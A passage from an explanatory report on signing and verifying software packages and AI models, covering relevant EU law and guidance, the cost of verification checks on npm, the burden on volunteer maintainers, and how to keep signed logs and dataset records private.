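|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs and human oversight | Implied at most, because unsigned logs are easier to alter |
| Cyber Resilience Act, bill of materials | Law, with reporting obligations from September 2026 | A machine-readable list of a product's software components | Names the list, which is one part of provenance |
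| Joint guidance on AI data security, 2025 | Guidance | Signed data, signed revisions and a record of sources | Names both |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the European Union's law on the security of products with digital parts. According to Shan, it requires a software bill of materials. This is a list of a program's components, just as a bill of materials for AI is a list of a model's components.

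Shan also cites joint guidance from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that urges organisations to adopt AI agents carefully. The US standards agency NIST has started an initiative on standards for agents' security and identity, but neither the guidance nor the initiative creates a legal duty.

A buyer who needs signed releases should therefore require them in the contract. The contract can name the five tests, the time allowed for the trace and what happens after a failed test. These terms are easier to enforce than a promise to follow best practice, because both sides can see whether the system rejected the altered file.

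### Cost and the burden on volunteers

Verifying a model adds less delay if its digest is computed during the download. Kliukovkin found that this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate check afterwards added up to 53%. For a 40-minute download, that would be at most about two seconds, compared with up to 21 minutes.

Blocked work can be a bigger problem. With pnpm's setting on, Santos-Grueiro couldn't install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages or 76 of 997 recently updated ones. Fourteen of the 16 popular packages failed because a maintainer had published one release, a security fix for an old version of the package semver, by hand and without provenance. A team can exempt that exact version after reading it and keep the check for all others.

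False alarms also depend on how strictly the check compares identities. Many signing certificates name the branch or tag of a release as well as the project. Comparing the full identity raised an alarm for 75.8% of packages with at least two signatures from such certificates. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced the share to 13.9%.

The objection about cost is strongest for a small team that can introduce only one measure. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases that attackers had published with stolen credentials. Pnpm's setting flagged 17, and the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding evidence. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, so such a team should probably start with a waiting period. Pnpm's setting did flag all five releases that the wait would have missed.

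Kalu and Davis point out that the registry's protections no longer apply to packages once a company copies them to a network with no internet connection, so signing matters more there.

Volunteers can fairly complain if companies demand signatures without offering help. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that getting started is the hard part, and that maintainers who begin signing tend to continue. It also found that requiring signatures increases their number, and that dedicated tools improve their quality.

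Registries can therefore take over most of the work. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle that signs models automatically when their authors upload them with the usual tools. This saves the authors effort but proves less than a signature made during training, because someone who steals an author's account could also get a model signed by uploading it.

Companies can also do some of the checking without asking volunteers for anything. In a comparison on 600 packages, Solarin and colleagues' automatic rebuilds verified 331, while Google's OSS Rebuild, which uses build instructions tailored to each package, verified 158. The remaining failures often come from details that build servers could record automatically, such as the versions of their tools.

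### Privacy and confidentiality

A public signature can reveal who worked on a project and when. If the certificate contains a volunteer's email address, the transparency log will keep it permanently. A project can avoid this by having its release job sign in the project's name. The public record then identifies the repository and the job, while the project privately records who approved the release.

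Agents' logs are more sensitive because they can contain customer data, passwords and private conversations. As with training files, a company can delete a log for privacy reasons and keep its digest in the signed record that Kainan and Hershman propose. That record also contains the responsible person's login or email address, so the company should keep it private or identify the person by a work account without a personal name.

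A company could agree to keep logs of what its agents did for a fixed period, remove passwords and personal data from the logs before signing them, and let an auditor read a sample during that period.

A company can keep a complete record of its data sources without publishing it. This addresses a further objection from developers, that the list could expose trade secrets or confidential licences, or show attackers which sites to poison. The company can publish the dataset's root digest, let an auditor inspect the list under a confidentiality agreement, and supply Merkle proofs for the files the auditor selects.

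Special hardware may reduce how much the auditor has to see. Liu and Tsai describe processors that sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The auditor could compare the digests in that statement with those in the company's record without receiving the data. She would still have to trust the hardware, and the statement would not show whether the data was harmless.

Confidential audits leave the public dependent on the auditor. A website owner can't tell from a root digest alone whether a model learned from her pages. To answer her without publishing the whole list, the company can search its records for her site and let the auditor confirm the result.
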